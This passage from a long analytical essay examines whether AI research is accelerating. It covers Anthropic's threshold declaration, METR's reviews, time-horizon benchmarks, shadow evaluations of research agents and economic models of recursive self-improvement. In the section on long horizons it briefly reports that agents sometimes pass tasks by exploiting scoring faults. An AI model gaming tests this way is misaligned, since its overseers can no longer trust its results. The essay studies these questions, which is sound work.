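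OpenAI's High threshold therefore concerns how much a model helps researchers, while the speed test for its Critical threshold concerns how much faster progress becomes. That test is much stricter than Anthropic's. A company whose progress had doubled in speed would meet Anthropic's standard but fall far short of the fivefold speed-up that Critical requires.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets separate levels for acceleration and automation. The company reaches the acceleration level when the use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level when AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Google DeepMind then has to strengthen its security and review the case for safety, including before large-scale internal use. OpenAI and Google DeepMind revise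 these documents from time to time, so the wording may have changed.

### Anthropic's assessments from February to September

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR criticised the argument in its May *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Besides the weaknesses of the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up AI research before fully automating it.

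METR wrote that, with only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because more evidence had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. The lack of public reports is weaker evidence than the tests, because a company could keep such automation secret.

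Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August, rated the risk from automated R&D as "low". However, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company was noticeably less sure than before, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Such tests can no longer distinguish a model that could replace a researcher from one that is merely very good at the tasks, so the pace of progress matters more to the assessment.

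Anthropic wrote in August that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, though it believed its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster trends.

In the September system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated the pace at 1.5 or more, which does not rule out that it had reached 2.

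### METR's review and Cotra's reading

In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Zinner takes this threshold to be the doubling that Anthropic later said it had reached.

METR had read a private version of the August report and thought that the public version understated the acceleration. METR calculated that the private version's figures imply a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2" was therefore literally true, but nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

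Ajeya Cotra went further. After reading Anthropic's policy and her METR colleagues' report on the company, she wrote that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed". She was judging the situation in October, so she could be right even if Anthropic was still below the threshold in July.

METR's findings support her on two of the policy's conditions. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, and it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. It has little confidence in the second finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. It is harder to tell whether the pace has doubled in the policy's sense.

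### How the baseline changes the verdict

Suppose that a company's models gained 7 points on a capabilities index in one year and 13 in the next, both with little help from AI. In the third year, with a lot of help from AI, its released models gained 17 points. Its best unreleased model was another 3 points ahead, for a gain of 20. The company's acceleration is then any of these:

| Baseline | Released models only | Unreleased models included |
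|---|---|---|
| Slower earlier year (7 points) | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Average of the two years (10 points) | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Faster earlier year (13 points) | 1.3 | 1.5 |

METR's estimate of 1.9 resembles the middle row, because METR compared the past year with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison like the one in the bottom row. Anthropic says the 2025 speed-up came mostly from causes other than AI. If so, the baseline may need to include that faster period, and double the average pace would not necessarily be double the fastest pace.

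The baseline is also less informative if Anthropic was only catching up with its rivals. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz sees some support for this in Epoch's index, where Anthropic's models used to trail OpenAI's but Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is now about level with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Even if a company's pace of progress doubles, AI may not have doubled it, because part of the rise may have other causes. Suppose the pace rises from 10 points a year to 20, and AI causes 80% of the rise, which is METR's rough figure for Anthropic. Without AI, the company would have gained 12 points, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. At the same 80% share, the pace would have to reach almost 27 points a year for AI alone to have doubled it. Anthropic may intend a looser test, since it asks only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Cotra's reading is reasonable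 under that test, although METR's central estimate falls short of a full doubling by AI alone.

Unreleased models should count, because the policy covers the company's overall pace, including acceleration it expects but has not yet seen. But the index may not capture what these models add. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes a model more capable than Mythos 5, which Anthropic disclosed in its August report. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the unreleased model was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's index, or about a month of progress. Yet it scored far above Mythos Preview's 54.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers.

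Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic deliberately left out many general skills because it built Model 2 only for internal use. If he is right, a general index could miss some of the gains that matter most for AI research and so understate the true acceleration.

### Anthropic's declaration

Anthropic changed its position over two weeks, in successive versions of the prospectus for its share offering. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. On 10 November, it dropped that last statement and wrote that "we have met this threshold based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress.

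UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that, in the prospectus, Anthropic also said it does not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and create new frontier models on its own without meaningful human oversight. The company was considering a policy change to preserve human control. The declaration is therefore about faster research by people and AI together, and Anthropic has not claimed full automation.

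A good reason to count expected acceleration is that benchmark scores start rising faster only after the research behind them is finished. A company that waited for the scores to rise faster might put its safeguards in place too late.

But outsiders cannot check what Anthropic expects. According to Zinner, the filing does not specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing material that included forecasts for future models. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. His newsletter credits a bot as co-author, but it links the quotations to the filings, so readers can check them.

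Anthropic's motives are harder to judge because it made the declaration in a prospectus. Companies tend to disclose risks liberally there, since investors can sue over those they leave out. Fear of lawsuits, or a wish to impress investors, could lead Anthropic to declare the threshold met early. But the declaration brings extra work and scrutiny, and the company had resisted making it in August and September.

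Rodriguez reports that Anthropic planned to make its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything in its AI development, by the time it reached the threshold. But in the filing that declared the threshold met, the company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow. Five days earlier, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish had promised that one of those reports would cover where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy, and new steps on safety and security.

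Anthropic also decides who may check its judgement. Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic while METR relies on the company's cooperation, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic says it is giving six people from METR "employee-like" access to its offices and research staff, but it grants this access under its own policy. Bank examiners are held to far stricter standards of independence.

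In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes to put some of this into law. His outline for legislation includes audits, embedded evaluators and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He says Anthropic's steps towards these principles have so far been voluntary.

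## How much research AI can do without human direction

AI can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. To replace them, it would have to choose a question, design a test that could answer it, run the test and judge what the result means. Most published measurements cover running tests, which is what AI does best. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions at Anthropic on its own, although The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

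### What a time horizon measures

The best-known of these measurements is METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures a task's length by the average time of those who succeed, or by an estimate where it has no reliable times. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

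Anthropic wrote that METR had found Claude Mythos Preview able to work for at least 16 hours. This blurred the difference between how long a task takes a person and how long an AI can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks close to its 50% horizon. In METR's original estimates, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Someone who wants to hand over a task of that length has to find out which group the task belongs to.

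The professionals, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers, also start each task without knowing the project, so a researcher who knows the code well might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when it grades their work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

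Witkin concludes in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He objects that its tasks involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource and rarely penalize mistakes, and that METR relied on a very small, biased sample of people. These are good reasons not to equate a 12-hour horizon with 12 hours of a researcher's work. They matter less for comparisons between models, which are all given the same tasks.

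### Seven months, four months or 89 days

The growth rate of the horizon depends on which models and tasks one includes. In January, METR (2026) compared its older set of tasks with a revised one:

| Models released | Task set | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Revised, with older results for models before 2023 | 196 days (6.5 months) |
| Since 2023 | Older | 165 days (5.4 months) |
| Since 2023 | Revised | 131 days (4.3 months) |
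| Since 2024 | Older | 109 days (3.6 months) |
| Since 2024 | Revised | 89 days (2.9 months) |

METR rounds the longest of these to seven months. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have both given figures of about four months, though the institute's figure is for the 80% horizon.

The 89-day figure is the least certain because it covers the fewest models and depends heavily on the choice of tasks. After METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Although the models had not changed, raising the recent estimates and lowering the old ones makes growth look faster.

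*METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from 2026, predicts that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts at tasks) takes up a sizable fraction of spending on compute. A company can fairly easily increase this spending tenfold while it is a small part of the budget, but later it can grow little faster than the budget itself. This reasoning is plausible, but the data do not yet show a return to the old pace. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

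### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it introduced in January. To find the task length at which a model starts to fail, METR needs enough tasks that the model cannot do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were at least eight hours long, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

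Cheating adds to the uncertainty. An agent can sometimes pass a task without doing it, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring. METR looks for such runs and has to decide how to count them. For one model, the estimated horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. At the 89-day rate, that difference would represent more than a year of progress.

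To measure stronger models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used much longer tasks and some open-ended ones in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon on the new tasks was about a working week.

### From a week to a month

If Astra's 50% horizon was 40 hours when OpenAI released it in early September 2026, and a month contains four working weeks, the horizon has to double twice to reach a month. That would happen around the end of February 2027 if each doubling takes 89 days, or around the start of October 2027 if each takes 196 days.

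Both dates assume that:

- Astra's horizon really was 40 hours. If it was 20, the horizon needs another doubling, which adds about three months to the earlier date and six and a half to the later one.
- Growth continues at a steady rate.
- Longer tasks are harder in the same way as shorter ones. A month-long project may require things that a week-long task does not test, such as abandoning a plan after two weeks of work.
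- Success half the time is enough. Naam gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as three hours, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio holds for later models, the 80% horizon reaches a month in autumn 2027 at the faster rate and in early 2029 at the slower one.
- METR's tasks resemble research.

The last assumption matters most, because a model could reach a month-long horizon on well-specified tasks and still need someone to specify them.

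### Research tasks with an automatic score

AI has made its most impressive gains on tasks where a computer measures each attempt. For example, Claude achieved an average 52-fold speed-up on Anthropic's training code. But Anthropic supplied the code and chose the goal and the measure. The possible speed-up also depends on how inefficient the code is at the start.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, progress gets much harder once people have removed most of the inefficiency. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and let each spend up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

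METR used these results to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget below which AI achieves more improvement than people for the same money and above which it achieves less. METR's estimates for the six models ranged from zero to $3,300. These figures depend on a rough estimate that people spend 16 hours, or about $2,500, on each 1% gain. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle be added to the project, but that many were not very original.

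Agents may do better with a larger search. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the company Prime Intellect that its agents beat the contest's human baseline after a large automated search of training configurations.

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers worked on a problem closer to ordinary research. They looked for ways to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it, which is a small-scale version of people supervising AI more capable than themselves. Several agents worked in parallel, and a computer scored each method by how well the resulting model performed. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, who ran the experiment, reported that the agents got better results than people did in a limited comparison. The agents had to find the methods themselves, but people had chosen the problem and decided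 what would count as success.

### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test AI on research without such a score. One approach is to submit AI-written papers to conferences without telling reviewers which ones AI wrote. In 2025, the company Sakana entered three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 in a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But conference reviews are inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would reject about half of the accepted papers. Companies can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

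In a "shadow evaluation", an AI agent instead receives the main question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade its answer. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the question. Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about how language models' personas are structured and how well people can control them. The other is about how to detect when data in a table have drifted from the data a model was trained on.

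Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for their own use of the model, additional money for experiments, and full access to a computer and the web. The authors gave no hints about promising approaches and scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents carried out the work well. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before seeing any results, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. That did not happen, although the team had to repair a bug in the software that ran the agents.

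The agents also began with reasonable ideas, similar to the researchers' own early ones, but designed poor tests for them. They used small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on an idea when it failed one of these weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches to detecting drift and rejected them all within 14 hours. It spent the remaining time, about 110 hours, arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, a co-author of the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

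The agents also used criticism poorly. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. In 15 rounds of review, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The AI reviewers look promising as judges, but both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would recognise a good one.

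Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. The agent used up its budget in just over two days, mostly on testing ideas, and had little left to develop the best one. It did find a real dataset to work with, but otherwise failed in much the same ways as before.

These results are better evidence of what agents do wrong than of how far they are from human researchers. Nobody gave an outside researcher the same six days, and many good researchers would also fail to produce a publishable paper in that time. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The project's leaders acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But they published the expert reviews, and lack of time does not explain why the agents left so much of their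 budget unused.

The models are no longer the newest, and Kirgis and colleagues could not test what was then Anthropic's strongest model. They plan to repeat the evaluation with more papers and stronger models.

### Choosing what to study

People chose the question before the shadow evaluations began. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's planned "automated AI researcher" would set its own questions, unlike the company's current "research intern".

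METR's November update included a test closer to this work, in which models had to design new AI evaluations. This requires deciding what is worth measuring and how. METR's researchers did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff design evaluations for a living and judge them by a high standard, but an AI that replaced researchers would have to satisfy people like them.

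Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at smaller research choices. gentic.news reports that Anthropic compared how well models and people picked the next step in a research session. The best model's choice beat the human one 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But as in TasteVal, the models worked on a problem that someone else had already picked.

gentic.news also reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points to 76% in May 2026. Kirgis and colleagues note that a language model judged the success of these sessions. After the shadow evaluations, in which AI reviewers were more lenient than the human experts, such ratings need checking by people.

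### What happens inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Agents have become so good at fixing problems with research software that one support team has stopped holding office hours.

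OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to pursue to communicating the results. Output of every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. This share probably understates AI's part in planning, because OpenAI measured how much text the agents produced, and a decision that determines months of work may take one sentence. Still, OpenAI says people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

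People also have to step in while the agents work. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes involved at least one human intervention. But success rates rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures AI's role in the company's research more directly. Its main figure, the share of the work that Claude "leads", rose to 26% between February and August 2026. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Naam reports that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the company's R&D tasks, but that Anthropic recorded no task that Claude completed autonomously.

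Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. A model that always rates too high would inflate the share in both months, so this bias can't explain the whole rise. But a model could still mistake an agent that writes most of the text for one that directs the work. Researchers could measure how often this happens by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings.

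### Naam's 15 minutes

Naam used OpenAI's data to estimate a time horizon for real research tasks. Without human help, the models succeeded on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that their 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, was roughly 15 minutes for January to July. July's results were similar to the average for the whole period. From Epoch's capabilities index, he calculates that GPT-5.6 Sol should have had an 80% horizon of about four hours on METR's tasks, or 16 times as long.

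In November, Naam repeated the calculation with newer data. He estimated about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, whose figure he had raised to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. OpenAI had updated its method, so the 16 minutes is not directly comparable with the earlier 15. Naam found that the horizon did grow between June and October, but far more slowly than METR's trend.

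Naam concedes that the two kinds of task are not the same. The 15-minute figure may also understate what the models can do. A researcher may step in because she has changed her mind or because a quick correction saves time, even if the agent would eventually have succeeded. Researchers also give better models harder work. OpenAI says they increasingly hand over longer and higher-level tasks. If tasks of a given length have also become harder, the measured horizon can stay flat while the models improve.

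The 80% threshold is also close to the 86% success rate on the shortest tasks, so a small change in what counts as failure can change the horizon a lot. Naam says his conclusions hold under different adjustments, which is somewhat reassuring.

The exact number of minutes is therefore weaker evidence against METR's trend than the frequency of human help. If researchers often have to help agents within an afternoon's work, a system that runs whole projects unaided is probably not close, unless the newest models are much better than those in OpenAI's data.

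### Why the two kinds of test disagree

An automatic score lets an agent replace good judgement with many attempts. If only 1% of its ideas work, but it can try 500 and have a computer measure each one, it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that works. Without a reliable measure, the agent may not know which ideas are good. It then needs to design an informative test and recognise when a failure is due more to the test than to the idea, which is where the agents in the shadow evaluations went wrong.

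How much research AI can do without human direction depends largely on how often a leading company's research can be usefully scored. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development needs open-ended research. If most progress comes from making code faster and improving scores on existing measures, as Clark's account of "schlep" suggests, AI could take over most of the work even if it could not write a good conference paper.

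Someone has to choose the measures and notice when they stop being useful. In Amazon's experiment with self-training agents, people told the agents in advance which of two scores mattered more. An AI that directed its own research would have to work out for itself which scores mattered.

### A test that would decide the matter

A larger set of shadow evaluations would be a good start. Researchers could use 30 unpublished questions instead of two, give outside specialists the same time and money as the agents, and have graders judge the papers without knowing who wrote them. This would show whether AI can answer open-ended questions as well as people can, but people would still be choosing the questions.

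A company could test how much research AI can do without human direction by giving an AI system and a team of its human researchers the same model, the same chips and six months to find improvements. Nobody would suggest ideas to the AI or correct it during that time. The company would then train one new model with the AI's changes and another with the team's, and outsiders would compare them on tests chosen after the work had ended. One win could be luck, so the company would have to run the contest several times and publish every result.

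The AI would no longer need human direction for this kind of research if it regularly matched the team. If it did so only when people chose its questions, a company could automate most of the labour but would still need a few researchers to decide what to study.

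## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Even when research is fully automated, it keeps speeding up only if better AI adds research capacity faster than the remaining problems get harder. Economists have long studied this balance in other industries, and several recent papers apply their models to AI.

### The Jones model

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model in which the pace of discovery depends on how much research people do and on how much they have already discovered. For AI, let A be algorithmic efficiency and R be research effort, which includes researchers, their AI assistants and the compute for their experiments. The yearly gain in efficiency is proportional to R^λ × A^(1−β). Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

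growth rate of A = constant × R^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) describes what *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the "stepping-on-toes effect". Twice as many researchers working at once produce less than twice as much, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate, so λ is usually below one. The exponent β (beta) describes the "fishing-out effect", the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If both are 0.5, quadrupling research effort doubles the growth rate, but growth returns to its old rate once efficiency has also quadrupled.

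If a laboratory keeps its research effort constant, its progress therefore slows whenever β is above zero. To keep progress steady, it has to keep adding effort. When progress is steady, efficiency grows by λ/β percent for each 1% growth in effort. The ratio λ/β is called the return to research.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research. Studies of software and AI algorithms suggest that progress there also would not sustain itself without help from AI. Noahpinion reports Garicano and Imas's finding that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which means β is probably above zero. Runaway progress is still possible, because AI might add research effort fast enough to compensate.

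### The loop through better AI

Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues describe this loop with the return to research and two other elasticities:

- **y** is the response of capability to efficiency, the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%.
- **x** is the response of research effort to capability, the percentage by which effort rises when capability rises by 1%.

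Suppose the company's staff, chips and training compute stay fixed. A 1% rise in efficiency then raises research effort by x × y percent, so R grows in proportion to A^(xy). Putting this into the Jones formula makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λxy − β). Growth speeds up as A rises only if λxy is greater than β, or, dividing by β, if

(λ/β) × x × y > 1

The product on the left is the strength of the loop. If it is 0.5, a 1% improvement leads to enough extra research for another 0.5% improvement, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on, with the additions shrinking towards zero.

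A loop with a strength below one can still speed up progress a great deal while a company keeps hiring and buying chips. At a strength of 0.5, a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on. These further gains add up to another 1%, so the loop eventually doubles the rate of algorithmic progress. In general, a loop of strength s multiplies the rate by 1/(1 − s). But if the company stopped adding people and chips, progress would slow down again.

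### A threshold of 15% per index point

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into this condition in September 2026. They put the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experimental compute had each been growing about threefold a year.

They measured capability with Epoch's index, the ECI. Tripling a model's training compute has typically added about 7 points to its score, and they assumed that tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same. They defined capability so that one index point counts as one unit on a logarithmic scale, which makes y about 6.5. The choice of scale does not affect the strength of the loop, because if each point counted as twice as large a rise in capability, y would double and x would halve.

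With these values, the loop exceeds one if each additional index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research more than 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 Anthropic release that scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. A factor of four over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.6.

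In a year when efficiency triples, models gain about 7 points from better algorithms. If each point raises research effort by 9%, those gains make effort about 1.9 times as large. Effort has to triple to maintain the pace, so people and chips have to supply the rest of the increase.

### The weakest number in the calibration

The response of research effort to capability is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it, and they consider the fourfold uplift very likely an overestimate. It is also an uplift for people, whereas research effort includes experiments that AI may not make any cheaper. The return to research is uncertain too, because estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. Changing one or two inputs moves the result a long way:

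| Change to the calibration | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| Uplift is 2.5, as Kwa estimates, instead of 4 | 0.4 |
| Uplift is 4, but people's work is only 55% of research effort, as in Greenblatt's rule of thumb | 0.3 |
| Both of these corrections | 0.2 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, an estimate for the early training of frontier-scale models | 0.5 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, a 2026 estimate for all stages of training | 1.2 |

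The tenfold estimate would put the loop above one only if research effort still grew threefold a year, and it has probably grown faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grew much faster than threefold a year, OpenAI got less progress per unit of effort, and the return to research was lower.

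The central finding of METR's report on Anthropic, which appeared seven weeks after this calibration, is that capabilities are improving about twice as fast as before. That speed-up does not require a loop above one. Cotra estimates that such a doubling means algorithms improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which a loop of 0.6 or slightly more would eventually produce. A weaker loop would be enough if larger training runs, which also make AI a better researcher, contributed to the speed-up.

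A loop above one would also pass through a doubling on its way to faster growth, and a surge in spending could produce one too, so we cannot distinguish these cases from the doubling alone. Hyperdimensional reports that sceptics of METR's study attribute Anthropic's progress to spending on compute, which is growing even faster than capabilities. Compute that a company buys with investors' money comes from outside the loop, so the progress it adds is not evidence that the loop is strong.

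More worryingly, the report implies that each index point may now add more to research effort than it used to. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the true figure to be rising. The uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October was twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort really doubled, the rise meets the threshold provided the newer model was no more than about 4.5 index points ahead. Anthropic's internal models were gaining about 1.5 points a month in the summer, so three months of progress at that rate would put the company almost exactly at the threshold.

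That calculation assumes the polls are accurate, but METR considers them very weak evidence. If people's work is 55% of research effort, the same doubling corresponds to only about 8% a point, which gives a loop of about 0.55. The same correction also reduces the earlier average, to about 5%, so both versions suggest that the loop was getting stronger during 2026.

### Eth and Davidson's *r*

The calibration describes a laboratory where people still do much of the work. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, ask what would happen once AI did all of it. More efficient algorithms would then let the laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips. If doubling efficiency doubles research effort, x × y equals one, and whether progress speeds up depends only on the return to research.

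Eth and Davidson call this return *r*. It is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles once. Suppose a company has done 100 units of research to date, and its AI researchers work twice as fast after each doubling of software:

| *r* | Research needed for the first doubling | Research needed for the second doubling | Time for the second, compared with the first |
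|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41 units | 59 units | About 0.7 times as long |
| 1 | 100 units | 200 units | The same |
| 0.5 | 300 units | 1,200 units | Twice as long |

The second doubling takes more research than the first in every case. At *r* = 2 it needs 59 units instead of 41, but the researchers are now twice as fast, so it takes about 0.7 times as long. At *r* = 0.5 it needs four times as much research, so it takes twice as long even though the researchers are twice as fast. Each further doubling changes the time by the same factor.

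Estimates of *r* fall both above and below one. Even among the values of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite, most have uncertainty ranges that extend below one. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They found a lot of probability that *r* is above one, but with very large uncertainty, and warned that the available measures of research input and output are very imperfect.

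The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues implies an *r* of about 1. It assumes that efficiency grows threefold each year. Substituting other published estimates of that growth gives values of *r* from 0.4, based on progress measured on small models, to 2.1, based on the tenfold figure. The two calculations differ only in their estimates of how fast algorithms have improved, and the companies could largely settle that question by publishing their own records.

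Eth and Davidson conclude that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden guess that such an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period at about 20%, so even researchers who take the idea seriously consider a very large burst unlikely. Davidson and Houlden say that both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates, so the two do not confirm each other.

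Historical values of *r* may also be a poor guide to a workforce that grows very suddenly. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that, under the conventional model, returns look strong enough for an explosion if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. But those inputs grew by a few times a year. If a company went from thousands of researchers to millions, they might get in one another's way far more, which would lower λ and delay an explosion.

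Ord points out a bias in the other direction. Models based on efficiency count only how many AI researchers of the same quality a company can run. The company could also use its research to make them more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that helped more. He therefore treats such models as something of a lower bound on what might happen.

With Chan and colleagues' values of *r*, the calibration for today's laboratories gives a loop strength between 0.7 and 1.1, up from about 0.6. Full automation would raise it further, to *r* itself. So Chan and colleagues can expect an explosion after automation without claiming that one has already begun.

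### Naam's estimate

Naam claims that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is self-sustaining. The higher figure is plausible, because correcting the calibration for Kwa's lower uplift and for the share of research that isn't people's work gives 0.2.

Reaching 0.1 also requires assuming that algorithmic efficiency grows only about 1.7-fold a year. That is slower than most estimates, so Naam's lower figure requires a pessimistic choice for nearly every input.

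A loop of 0.2 is even compatible with the lower estimates of Anthropic's acceleration. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, which would make AI a better researcher even without better algorithms. Combined with that growth, a loop of 0.2 would eventually make algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast, close to the speedup needed for capabilities to improve 1.4 times as fast. A full doubling would also require a surge in other inputs.

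Naam's number is therefore a defensible estimate of the loop's strength in mid-2026. It is less useful for predicting what comes later, because research effort seems to be responding more and more strongly to capability. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

### Loops that reinforce each other

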